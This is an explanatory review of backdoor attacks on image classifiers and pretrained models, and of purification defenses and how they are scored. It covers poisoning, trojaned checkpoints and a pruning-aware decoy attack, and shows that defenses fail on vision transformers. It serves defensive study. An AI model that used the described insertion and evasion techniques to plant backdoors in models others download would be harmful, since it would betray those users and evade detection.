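# Why backdoor removal methods proven on small image classifiers often fail on large pretrained models

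## What backdoor purification does and how its success is scored

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Backdoor purification, sometimes called repair, mitigation or removal, means changing a trained model to disable its backdoor while preserving its normal ability. The defender does not know the trigger, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor at all.

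Most research on backdoor purification has used small image classifiers, and many methods do well on them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60% of the defenses act on a model after training. The models people now download are often far larger, and users often can't access the training data. The same methods often fail on these models. The cause could be the architecture, the training, how the backdoor was inserted, or a shortage of suitable clean data. Before weighing these explanations, it helps to know how success was measured.

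### From poisoned photographs to a purified checkpoint

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, which serves as an example here. The attacker takes photographs of stop signs, puts a yellow sticker on some of them, labels those as speed-limit signs and trains a network on the mixture. The share of training examples altered this way is the poisoning rate. The network learns to recognize signs and also to associate the sticker with the speed-limit label. The attacker then uploads the checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and adapt, to a public repository.

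A user who cannot afford to train a network may download one and test its accuracy on ordinary photographs. This test can miss a backdoor. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. Retraining the network for a new task may not remove the backdoor either. After Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish ones, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the image.

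So the user purifies the checkpoint before adapting it, with trusted data, which are examples the user believes to be free of poison. Abad and colleagues describe access to such a set as a standard assumption in the field. The user then measures accuracy again and goes on to the Swedish task, but cannot check whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger. The published success rates come from researchers, who can check because they planted the backdoor themselves.

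An attacker can insert a backdoor without controlling all of training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an insider who adds a few images to someone else's training set without knowing the model or the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to make the trigger work on a face-recognition system more than 90% of the time. The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, downloads a published network, retrains part of it on synthetic inputs for minutes to hours, and publishes it again, all without the original training data. The stage at which a backdoor enters a model is called its insertion route. Other routes include later fine-tuning, a direct edit of the weights, and an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the main model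 stays fixed. Someone who downloads a model can seldom tell from the file which route was used.

Four triggers recur in the experiments. BadNets uses a small fixed patch, such as a square in one corner. Blended (Chen and colleagues) faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly and smoothly, without adding new content. TrojanNN (Liu and colleagues) uses a stamp whose pixels the attacker computes from the model to strongly excite a few chosen neurons.

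Some of these triggers are much easier for people to notice than others. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from genuine ones, the error rate was 28% for WaNet and below 8% for each of four earlier triggers, including a patch and a blended picture. WaNet requires the attacker to control training. The attacker trains the network on additional images that have random warps and correct labels, so that it responds only to one particular warp.

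*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys purification methods, which fall into a few families. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on trusted data, in the hope that this also changes the weights behind the backdoor. Pruning removes or masks the neurons or weights that seem to carry the backdoor, such as neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that acts like the unknown trigger, and unlearning then trains the model to give correct answers when that change is present. Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a cleaner teacher, usually a fine-tuned copy of itself. Some methods combine two of these approaches, such as Fine-Pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes what is left.

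### Four kinds of model

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Each neuron depends on a limited region of the previous layer, and all neurons in a channel share the same filter. ResNets also have shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. ResNet-18, which is widely used in this literature, has about 11 million weights, a small number by current standards.

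A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An operation called attention lets each patch's vector incorporate information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. A convolutional network needs several layers before opposite corners of an image can influence the same neuron.

A contrastive encoder is a network trained to give similar vectors to matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, and different vectors to inputs that don't match. The network can be a ResNet or a vision transformer. The best-known example is CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker who wants a triggered photograph to count as a speed-limit sign has to move its vector close to the vectors of speed-limit signs or of a caption describing one.

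A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and many have billions of weights. A backdoor's trigger in such a model may be a phrase, and the attacker's chosen output can be anything from a wrong label to a page of insecure code.

Moving from a ResNet trained on small images to CLIP or a language model therefore changes the model's size, training objective, training data, output format and often its architecture all at once. If a purification method then fails, the failure alone is not enough to identify which change caused it.

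### The standard test

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an open code library with a public leaderboard, is the nearest thing to a common protocol. It uses four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. GTSRB has about 39,000 photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes. This range is modest, though wider than in most individual papers.

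The published evaluation uses four architectures on each dataset: PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18; VGG19-BN, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections; ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The poisoned share of the training set is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means 50 to 5,000 images. Across all datasets, architectures and poisoning rates, the evaluation tests 12 attacks and 16 defenses in 11,492 pairings.

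Fine-tuning and related methods usually use 5% of the model's training set as trusted data, free of poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images. Someone who downloads a checkpoint from a public repository may have no comparable data, and Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic in that setting.

Three measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that produce the attacker's chosen output. Recovered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. Since the model can't give an image both the attacker's label and the correct one, ASR and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%.

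The two can add up to much less. Suppose purification stops the model from classifying a triggered stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the model now classifies it as a yield sign. ASR has improved, but the driver is hardly safer because the model still misreads the sign. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall grew with the number of classes, from smallest on CIFAR-10 to largest on Tiny ImageNet.

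Song and colleagues successfully purified a small network, a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, by fine-tuning it on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack success rate (ASR) ended at 3.00%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 percentage points. But against Input-Aware, an attack that computes a different trigger for each image, neither fine-tuning nor distillation brought a small network's ASR down to 10% on any of the three datasets they tried.

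### One number for two results

Leaderboards need a single score, and the usual one is the defense effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both drops are fractions, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If purification lowers ASR from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 88%, the drops are 0.85 and 0.02, and DER is (0.85 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.915.

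A defense that does nothing lowers neither ASR nor clean accuracy, so its DER is 0.5. Readers who treat DER as a percentage of success can easily misjudge a score of 0.6 or 0.7. The table shows invented outcomes for the same starting model, which has an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 90%.

| After purification | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 95% | 90% | 0.500 |
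| The model guesses at random among ten classes | 10% | 10% | 0.525 |
| The trigger still works half the time | 50% | 90% | 0.725 |
| The worked example | 10% | 88% | 0.915 |

A defense that ruins the model thus scores slightly higher than one that leaves it unchanged. A defense that leaves the backdoor working on half of all attempts can still score 0.725. The formula gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy, whatever the application. A DER is hard to interpret without the underlying ASR and clean accuracy, which papers do not always report. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an ASR, but only 48% and 39% with a clean accuracy.

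DER does not include recovered accuracy. In the worked example, DER would be 0.915 whether recovered accuracy rose from 4% to 80% or only to 40%. Wu and colleagues therefore added a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which uses the same formula but replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in recovered accuracy. This score would be 0.87 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Averaging accuracy over classes can also hide damage. On CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), a widely used pruning method, to a network with a BadNets backdoor. Overall clean accuracy fell by 1.91 points, while accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers the average by only about half a point.

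The drop in clean accuracy is hard to interpret. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran BackdoorBench's defenses on poisoned models and on "twins" trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a backdoor. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points on models with a BadNets backdoor and by 0.13 on their twins. SAU, an unlearning method, lowered it by 1.39 points on the poisoned models and by 2.70 on the twins. Much of the loss that papers attribute to removing a backdoor may be loss that the method would cause on any model.

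Xu and colleagues also traced an unexpected rise in clean accuracy after purification, seen in the WaNet results, to a configuration file. BackdoorBench trains these models for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, but schedules the first learning-rate cut for epoch 100, so the cut never happens and the models stay under-trained. Fine-tuning then raises clean accuracy by supplying some of the missing training. DER counts this gain as a loss of zero because of the max(0, ·) in its formula. When the researchers switched to the benchmark's default schedule, the average effect of three defenses on the WaNet twins changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. The fault has little effect on rankings of defenses against a single attack, since all of them start from the same model, but it distorts comparisons between attacks and any claim that purification improved a model.

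These scores can also depend on information that the user with the traffic signs doesn't have. Purification methods have settings that someone must choose, such as how many neurons to prune or when to stop training. For each method, Song and colleagues kept the version with the best clean accuracy among those whose ASR was at most 10%. This is a reasonable way to study side effects, but measuring ASR requires the trigger. BackdoorBench's version of ANP also uses ASR on the test set to choose its pruning threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow, ANP's loss of clean accuracy on the never-poisoned BadNets twins rose from 2.49 points to 6.44.

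## How the same defenses perform on convolutional networks and vision transformers

Many researchers believe that defenses that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this claim, citing BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The most direct comparison is in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), where "trojan" means backdoor. Gu, Javidi and colleagues applied seven purification methods to a convolutional network and a transformer, each with the same two kinds of backdoor. The gap between the two networks was huge for one backdoor and inconsistent for the other.

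### Seven methods on two networks

The networks were PreAct-ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Both classified CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set with either BadNets or TrojanNN. The defender had either 5% or 1% (500 images) of the training set as trusted data. All the code came from BackdoorBench except the code for ETF-FT, the researchers' own method.

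Plain fine-tuning was the baseline. FT-SAM fine-tunes with a modified training rule that shrinks the neurons behind the backdoor. NAD uses distillation, and NPD inserts a layer meant to filter out the trigger's effect. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU use trigger inversion.

In the two tables, each cell gives ASR followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. A good result has low ASR and high clean accuracy.

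**BadNets**

| Method | ResNet, 5% trusted data | ResNet, 1% | Transformer, 5% | Transformer, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 95.1 / 89.0 | 95.1 / 89.0 | 87.1 / 95.4 | 87.1 / 95.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 / 91.6 | 22.0 / 90.2 | 20.5 / 96.1 | 36.9 / 95.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.0 / 91.6 | 1.1 / 89.9 | 0.3 / 96.1 | 2.7 / 95.6 |
| NAD | 2.2 / 91.3 | 10.2 / 88.9 | 2.1 / 94.3 | 29.4 / 95.2 |
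| NPD | 3.4 / 85.7 | 5.3 / 83.3 | 50.4 / 91.4 | 85.2 / 91.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2.4 / 92.2 | 8.1 / 90.3 | 1.9 / 96.4 | 6.2 / 94.3 |
| I-BAU | 5.5 / 88.8 | 32.8 / 86.2 | 10.9 / 26.0 | 68.7 / 12.9 |
| ETF-FT | 2.9 / 91.8 | 4.2 / 90.2 | 1.2 / 92.0 | 1.6 / 87.6 |

**TrojanNN**

| Method | ResNet, 5% trusted data | ResNet, 1% | Transformer, 5% | Transformer, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 99.9 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 91.2 | 100 / 96.7 | 100 / 96.7 |
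| Fine-tuning | 3.1 / 91.9 | 3.8 / 90.6 | 100 / 95.9 | 100 / 96.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 41.1 / 91.5 | 70.7 / 90.5 | 2.3 / 96.8 | 41.0 / 96.5 |
| NAD | 1.5 / 91.4 | 3.0 / 88.4 | 100 / 90.0 | 100 / 96.4 |
| NPD | 16.3 / 82.7 | 43.0 / 86.9 | 100 / 96.7 | 100 / 96.5 |
| FT-SAM | 8.1 / 90.8 | 12.2 / 87.5 | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 96.8 |
| I-BAU | 82.2 / 91.8 | 99.9 / 91.7 | 9.7 / 36.1 | 0.4 / 36.7 |
| ETF-FT | 0.0 / 92.4 | 0.0 / 91.0 | 10.8 / 95.3 | 10.1 / 95.0 |

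The difference was largest for the TrojanNN attack. With 5% trusted data, fine-tuning cut its ASR to 3.1% on the ResNet but left it at 100% on the transformer. NAD, NPD and FT-SAM also left it at 100% on the transformer, though all three had greatly reduced it on the ResNet. Clean accuracy on the transformer stayed between 90% and 97%, so it did not reveal the failure.

Results were better against BadNets. With 5% trusted data, Neural Cleanse, NAD and FT-SAM reduced the attack's ASR on the transformer to about 2% or less, as low as on the ResNet. NAD needed that much data; with only 500 images, it left the transformer's ASR at 29.4%. NPD did badly with either amount. So some of the older methods can remove a simple patch backdoor from a transformer, at least on CIFAR-10.

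I-BAU cut the BadNets ASR on the transformer to 10.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 26.0%, perhaps because its search for harmful input changes suits convolutional networks but not transformers. The resulting DER was 0.53, barely above the score for doing nothing. With 1% trusted data, the network was close to guessing among the ten classes on clean images and still gave the attacker's label to 68.7% of triggered ones. I-BAU also failed against TrojanNN on the ResNet, where it preserved accuracy but left the backdoor almost intact.

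Contrary to the expected order, Neural Cleanse performed far better on the transformer (2.3%) than on the ResNet (41.1%) against TrojanNN with 5% trusted data.

### Resetting the last layer

ETF-FT, the researchers' own method, is based on Neural Collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training set. The classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class and scores an image by comparing its features with each vector. During Neural Collapse, the features of each class gather around their average, and the class averages and weight vectors settle into the same symmetric arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). All vectors in this arrangement have equal length, and every pair is separated by the same angle, which is as wide as possible. For K classes the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), so with ten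 classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

A backdoor works against this symmetry because it requires the network to classify images of every class as one class whenever the trigger is present. Gu, Javidi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, the spread in the lengths of the weight vectors (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.009 in a clean network, 0.017 with 1% of the training data poisoned and 0.053 with 5%. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the target class consistently had a shorter vector than the others. However, the spread of features within classes and the match between features and the nearest class average differed little between clean and backdoored networks on CIFAR-10.

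To purify the network, the defender overwrites the last layer's weights with a randomly generated ETF, freezes them, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network on trusted data. Overwriting the layer removes any distortion the backdoor left there. The network can recover its accuracy because the new weights are known to be compatible with good classification.

On the transformer, ETF-FT reduced the TrojanNN ASR to 10.8% with 5% trusted data and 10.1% with 1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Clean accuracy fell more with BadNets, by 3.4 points with 5% trusted data and 7.9 points with 1%. ETF-FT was the only one of the seven methods to bring the ASR of both backdoors below 11% with both amounts of trusted data without ruining the model. With 5% trusted data, however, Neural Cleanse achieved lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than ETF-FT against both backdoors.

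Other tests of ETF-FT used only the ResNet. One simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored network with an ETF in its last layer from the start. ETF-FT still cut ASR from 90.7% to 2.6% with 5% trusted data. It also worked on a network whose training stopped as soon as it made no errors, which suggests that the method does not depend on long overtraining. Results varied more when the trigger was an Instagram-style filter over the whole picture. With the Gotham filter, ASR averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 20.7.

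### How far the comparison can be trusted

Each ResNet figure in the tables is an average of ten trials, while each transformer figure comes from a single trial. This matters because purification results vary widely between trials. Neural Cleanse's average of 41.1% against TrojanNN on the ResNet had a standard deviation of 48.0, close to the maximum possible for values between 0 and 100 with that average, so it must have removed the backdoor almost completely in some trials and hardly at all in others. The 2.3% on the transformer could therefore be a lucky run.

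Abad and colleagues saw similar instability when they repeated each defense ten times on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half.

Four methods, each run at two data budgets, all failed to weaken the TrojanNN backdoor on the transformer, so chance is a poor explanation for the results at 100%. However, all eight runs seem to have started from the same poisoned network, since the tables list only one set of starting values. The results are therefore strong evidence that this particular transformer resisted these methods, but weaker evidence that transformers in general do.

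Gu, Javidi and colleagues also did only light tuning on the transformer, adjusting batch size, learning rate and a few related settings for every method. A transformer has no obvious place for the extra layer that NPD adds, so they put it just before the last layer of the encoder. They acknowledge that many of the methods might do better with careful adaptation, but argue that someone who relies on another party to train a network is unlikely to have the expertise to adapt them. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it leaves open whether a method fails because of the transformer itself or because its settings are wrong.

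The transformer probably also differed from the ResNet in how it was trained. It scored over 95% on CIFAR-10, which is hard for a vision transformer without pretraining on a larger dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data as a common way to attack transformers. In its experiments, the BadNets attack failed on two smaller vision transformers at a poisoning rate of 1%, so the researchers raised the rate to 10%. When a ResNet learns the task and the backdoor together from scratch, and a transformer learns the backdoor after pretraining, differences in their results may come from how the backdoor was inserted as well as from the architecture.

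A defense's results can differ widely even between two ResNets. In BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 setup, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.5% on BadNets and NAD left 1.4%. In their own setup, the figures were 37% and 48%. They used a standard ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, while BackdoorBench's setup used PreAct-ResNet18 and 10%. Fine-tuning cleared the backdoor from all 11 models in BackdoorBench's setup but from only one of eight in theirs. Given differences this large, the ten-point gap between the ResNet and the transformer for fine-tuning against BadNets is weak evidence that architecture matters. The jump from 3% to 100% against TrojanNN is much harder to attribute to differences in setup.

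### Large tasks damage purification on every architecture

CIFAR-10 is too small to show how defenses perform on larger tasks, and few defense papers include tests on larger ones. In a survey by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defenses were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. According to the survey's conclusion, these defenses were tested only on those two datasets, but the word "only" is missing from its introduction. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most defenses were tested on about three datasets and one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet.

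Abad and colleagues then ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and an unpoisoned control. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Many of the defenses they tested act before or during training, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished checkpoint. The results for NAD and I-BAU do apply to checkpoints, because both are purification methods.

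On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best balance of high clean accuracy and low attack success rate (ASR). On the convolutional networks, it kept clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s, with an ASR of about 25%. I-BAU reached a similar ASR but lost much more clean accuracy. Even on networks that had never been poisoned, it reduced clean accuracy from about 80% to about 40%, averaged over the architectures.

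On ImageNet, average clean accuracy fell to 0.1% after NAD, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, and to between 1% and 2% after I-BAU. The same happened to networks with no backdoor. Abad and colleagues report severe damage from both methods on all four architectures, so the transformer architecture can't be the cause.

These runs also show why ASR means little once a model has collapsed. NAD's average ASR on ImageNet was 50% without any poisoned data. A network that predicts the same class for nearly every input can score 0% or 100%, depending on whether that class is the attack's target.

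Other kinds of defense give the clearest signs of an architecture effect in these experiments. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which acts during training, left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the defense is tuned to convolutional networks. MetaSift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet. It kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and ASR at most 1% on every architecture.

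Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, and they say this probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. An accuracy of 0.1% on a network that was never attacked more likely reflects a bad setting than a backdoor that is hard to remove. The results still show what would happen to a user who downloaded the published code and ran it on an ImageNet model.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the suspicion about settings or scale. On a ResNet-34 trained on 12 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels, NAD lowered average clean accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.2% and left an average ASR of 6.0%. I-BAU preserved accuracy about as well but left an average ASR of 30.7%, including 90.4% against Blended. Larger images alone therefore don't make these methods destroy a model's accuracy. The remaining possible causes are the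 number of classes, the size of the dataset and the settings, which changed together.

BackdoorBench suggests the same, with a smaller increase in size. Wu and colleagues compared DER across four datasets on PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned. For most defenses, DER was much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. This comparison didn't include a transformer either.

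A shortage of trusted images per class does not explain the lower score on Tiny ImageNet well. Five percent of Tiny ImageNet is 25 images per class, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 also has only 25 per class and most defenses held up there. The lower score isn't a simple effect of the formula either, because the unpoisoned ResNet's clean accuracy was only 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet, which left it less accuracy to lose than on the other datasets. A lower ASR before purification could account for part of the decline, because it would leave less for a defense to remove.

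### Newer methods that work on transformers

Methods published in 2026 have done better on transformers than I-BAU or plain fine-tuning did in 2024. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) introduces BI-BAU, a successor to I-BAU, and tests it on CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-B/32, with a classification layer on top. The researchers inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning the whole network for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned.

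The better of two versions of BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points on average, with an average Q-ASR of 5.1%. The other version lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, with a Q-ASR of 10.3%. Q-ASR concerns backdoor behavior that persists after purification and isn't interchangeable with the plain ASR in the tables above. I-BAU had lowered a similar transformer's accuracy by more than 60 points on the same dataset, so this kind of unlearning doesn't inevitably do that much damage to a transformer.

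Yang and colleagues propose Logit-Margin Repulsion, which uses logits, the scores a classifier computes for each class before choosing one. A trigger works by raising the logit of the attacker's class until it is the highest. If that logit is far enough below the others on clean images, the trigger may not raise it enough to change the prediction.

The defender must first find the attacker's target class. Yang and colleagues do this by training a copy of the model to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is close to chance. Normal knowledge fades faster than the backdoor, so they suspect the class that the damaged model still predicts most often. The method identified the right class in all their tests, including on a transformer.

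Purification then has two phases. In the first, the defender fine-tunes the model on trusted images from all the other classes, with an added penalty:

max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + m)

Here z_c is the logit of the suspected class c, and the second term is the highest logit among the other classes. The penalty is zero only when z_c is at least m below that logit, where m is normally 3. Another term keeps the remaining classes apart. In the second phase, the defender removes the last-layer inputs whose weights for the suspected class changed most during the first phase, then fine-tunes briefly so that the model recognizes genuine members of that class again.

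Yang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the margin. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features by a vector v, and let w_c and w_b be the last-layer weights of the suspected class and its strongest rival on the clean image. The suspected class can then gain at most (w_c − w_b)·v on its competitors, which can't exceed the length of w_c − w_b times the length of v. A margin larger than the greatest such gain would block the trigger on every image that has that margin. The defender can't calculate the gain without the trigger, so the value of 3 is based on experiments and isn't guaranteed to be large enough.

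For the transformer test, the researchers started from official pretrained ViT-Base weights and used the 12-class ImageNet subset. Their default poisoning rate was 10%. They describe the trusted data as about 1% of the training set in one place and as a random 1% of the test set in another; on either reading it is a small sample. The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* gives these results for the transformer:

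| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | Recovered accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.2% → 93.8% | 99.8% → 0.3% | 8.5% → 94.0% |
| Blended | 94.3% → 94.0% | 100% → 0.9% | 8.3% → 67.6% |
| WaNet | 94.8% → 93.8% | 99.4% → 0.5% | 8.9% → 92.9% |
| LIRA | 94.3% → 91.3% | 99.8% → 0.2% | 8.5% → 90.3% |

The LIRA attack learns a faint trigger while it trains the model. The attack success rate fell below 1% for all four attacks, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was three points. Against the Blended attack, the purified model almost never predicted the attacker's label but still misclassified nearly a third of the triggered images.

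These are the best results for a transformer among the methods described here, though on only 12 classes. Elsewhere in the supplement, the figures for Blended on two different convolutional networks are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether older methods fail on transformers. An abstract on the conference website states that most existing approaches do not generalize to them, but Yang and colleagues compared their method with older defenses only on convolutional networks. They did test ordinary fine-tuning on the transformer, where it left a BadNets ASR of 93.1%, but it also left 92.7% on a ResNet-18 in the same experiment. Both rates stayed high because the researchers had chosen a low learning rate and little trusted data so that fine-tuning alone would fail.

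## What pruning and trigger-search methods assume about a network

A defense can fail on a transformer because the network lacks a property the defense depends on, or because researchers adapted the defense badly or chose poor settings. The comparisons above rarely distinguish these causes. Examining the algorithms helps, because each depends on a specific property, and researchers can often check whether a transformer has it.

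### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that triggers often excite neurons that hardly respond to clean images. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a whole output channel. The defender works on the last convolutional layer:

1. Run trusted images through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
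2. Remove neurons one at a time, quietest first, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on trusted data.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried this on a face recognizer, a spoken-digit recognizer and a traffic-sign detector. The backdoors stopped working once the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, and clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Evidently, the networks had a lot of spare capacity that the backdoors used.

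The method assumes that clean and backdoor behavior occupy different neurons. The same paper describes an attack that violates this assumption. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet neurons, and trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, which forces both behaviors into the same neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them quiet. A defender who starts with the quietest neurons prunes only decoys at first. On the face recognizer, the attack success rate did not fall until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%.

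Fine-tuning after pruning made the defense work in most cases. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. For traffic signs, the rate counts any misclassification caused by the trigger as a success, which makes the attacker's task easier.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
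| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for every negative input. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg caution that they can't be sure the defense applies to other architectures. Vision transformers normally use GELU, a smoother function that gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, which makes a low average harder to interpret. A neuron that outputs 0.9 on a tenth of the images and −0.1 on the rest averages zero, although it may be essential for recognizing one class. With ReLU its average would be 0.09, and the defender would keep it longer. Ranking neurons by the average size of their output, ignoring the sign, would fix this problem, so it is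 a failure to adapt the method to GELU.

### Neurons that are easy to provoke

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) doesn't require backdoor neurons to be the quietest ones. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that cause errors when someone slightly changes their weights. For a neuron with weights w, bias b and activation function φ, the changed output is

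h = φ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

Here x is the neuron's input, and δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε. The algorithm searches across all neurons at once for the values of δ and ξ that most increase the loss on trusted images. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are.

Wu and Wang applied such changes to three ResNet-18 networks, two of them backdoored. With the same limit ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one and misclassified most of these images as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang suggest that a backdoor neuron is nearly inactive on clean images, and that larger weights and a larger bias can activate it without the trigger.

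To decide which neurons to remove, ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. The masks start at 1, and the algorithm adjusts them to solve

min over m of [ α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

L is the loss on trusted images, ⊙ means neuron-by-neuron multiplication, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, while the second rewards masks that leave the network stable under the worst small change. The algorithm alternates between finding that change and adjusting the masks, then removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. Learning the masks takes little data because a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, far fewer than it has weights.

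With 500 trusted images, ANP brought ASR below 4% in all six attack configurations that Wu and Wang tested on CIFAR-10, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Later results were much less consistent, and suggest that neuron pruning is unreliable even on convolutional networks, the kind it was designed for. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested ANP on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, poisoning rate and convolutional architecture. The median ASR after ANP was 16.7% with 100 trusted images per class and 51.4% with two. Fine-pruning did somewhat better, with medians of 12.4% and 29.5%.

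Pruning settings account for some of this. Wu and colleagues found that, on PreAct-ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, the settings of the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP strongly affected both attack success rate and clean accuracy.

### Channels that magnify small changes

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced CLP, which needs no images at all. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest number K for which

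‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. A trigger is often a small change to the image that produces a large change in the output. CLP assumes that the channels responsible for the backdoor have unusually large Lipschitz constants.

The exact constants are hard to compute, so CLP uses an upper bound. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

σ(W_k^(l)) × σ(W^(l−1)) × … × σ(W^(1))

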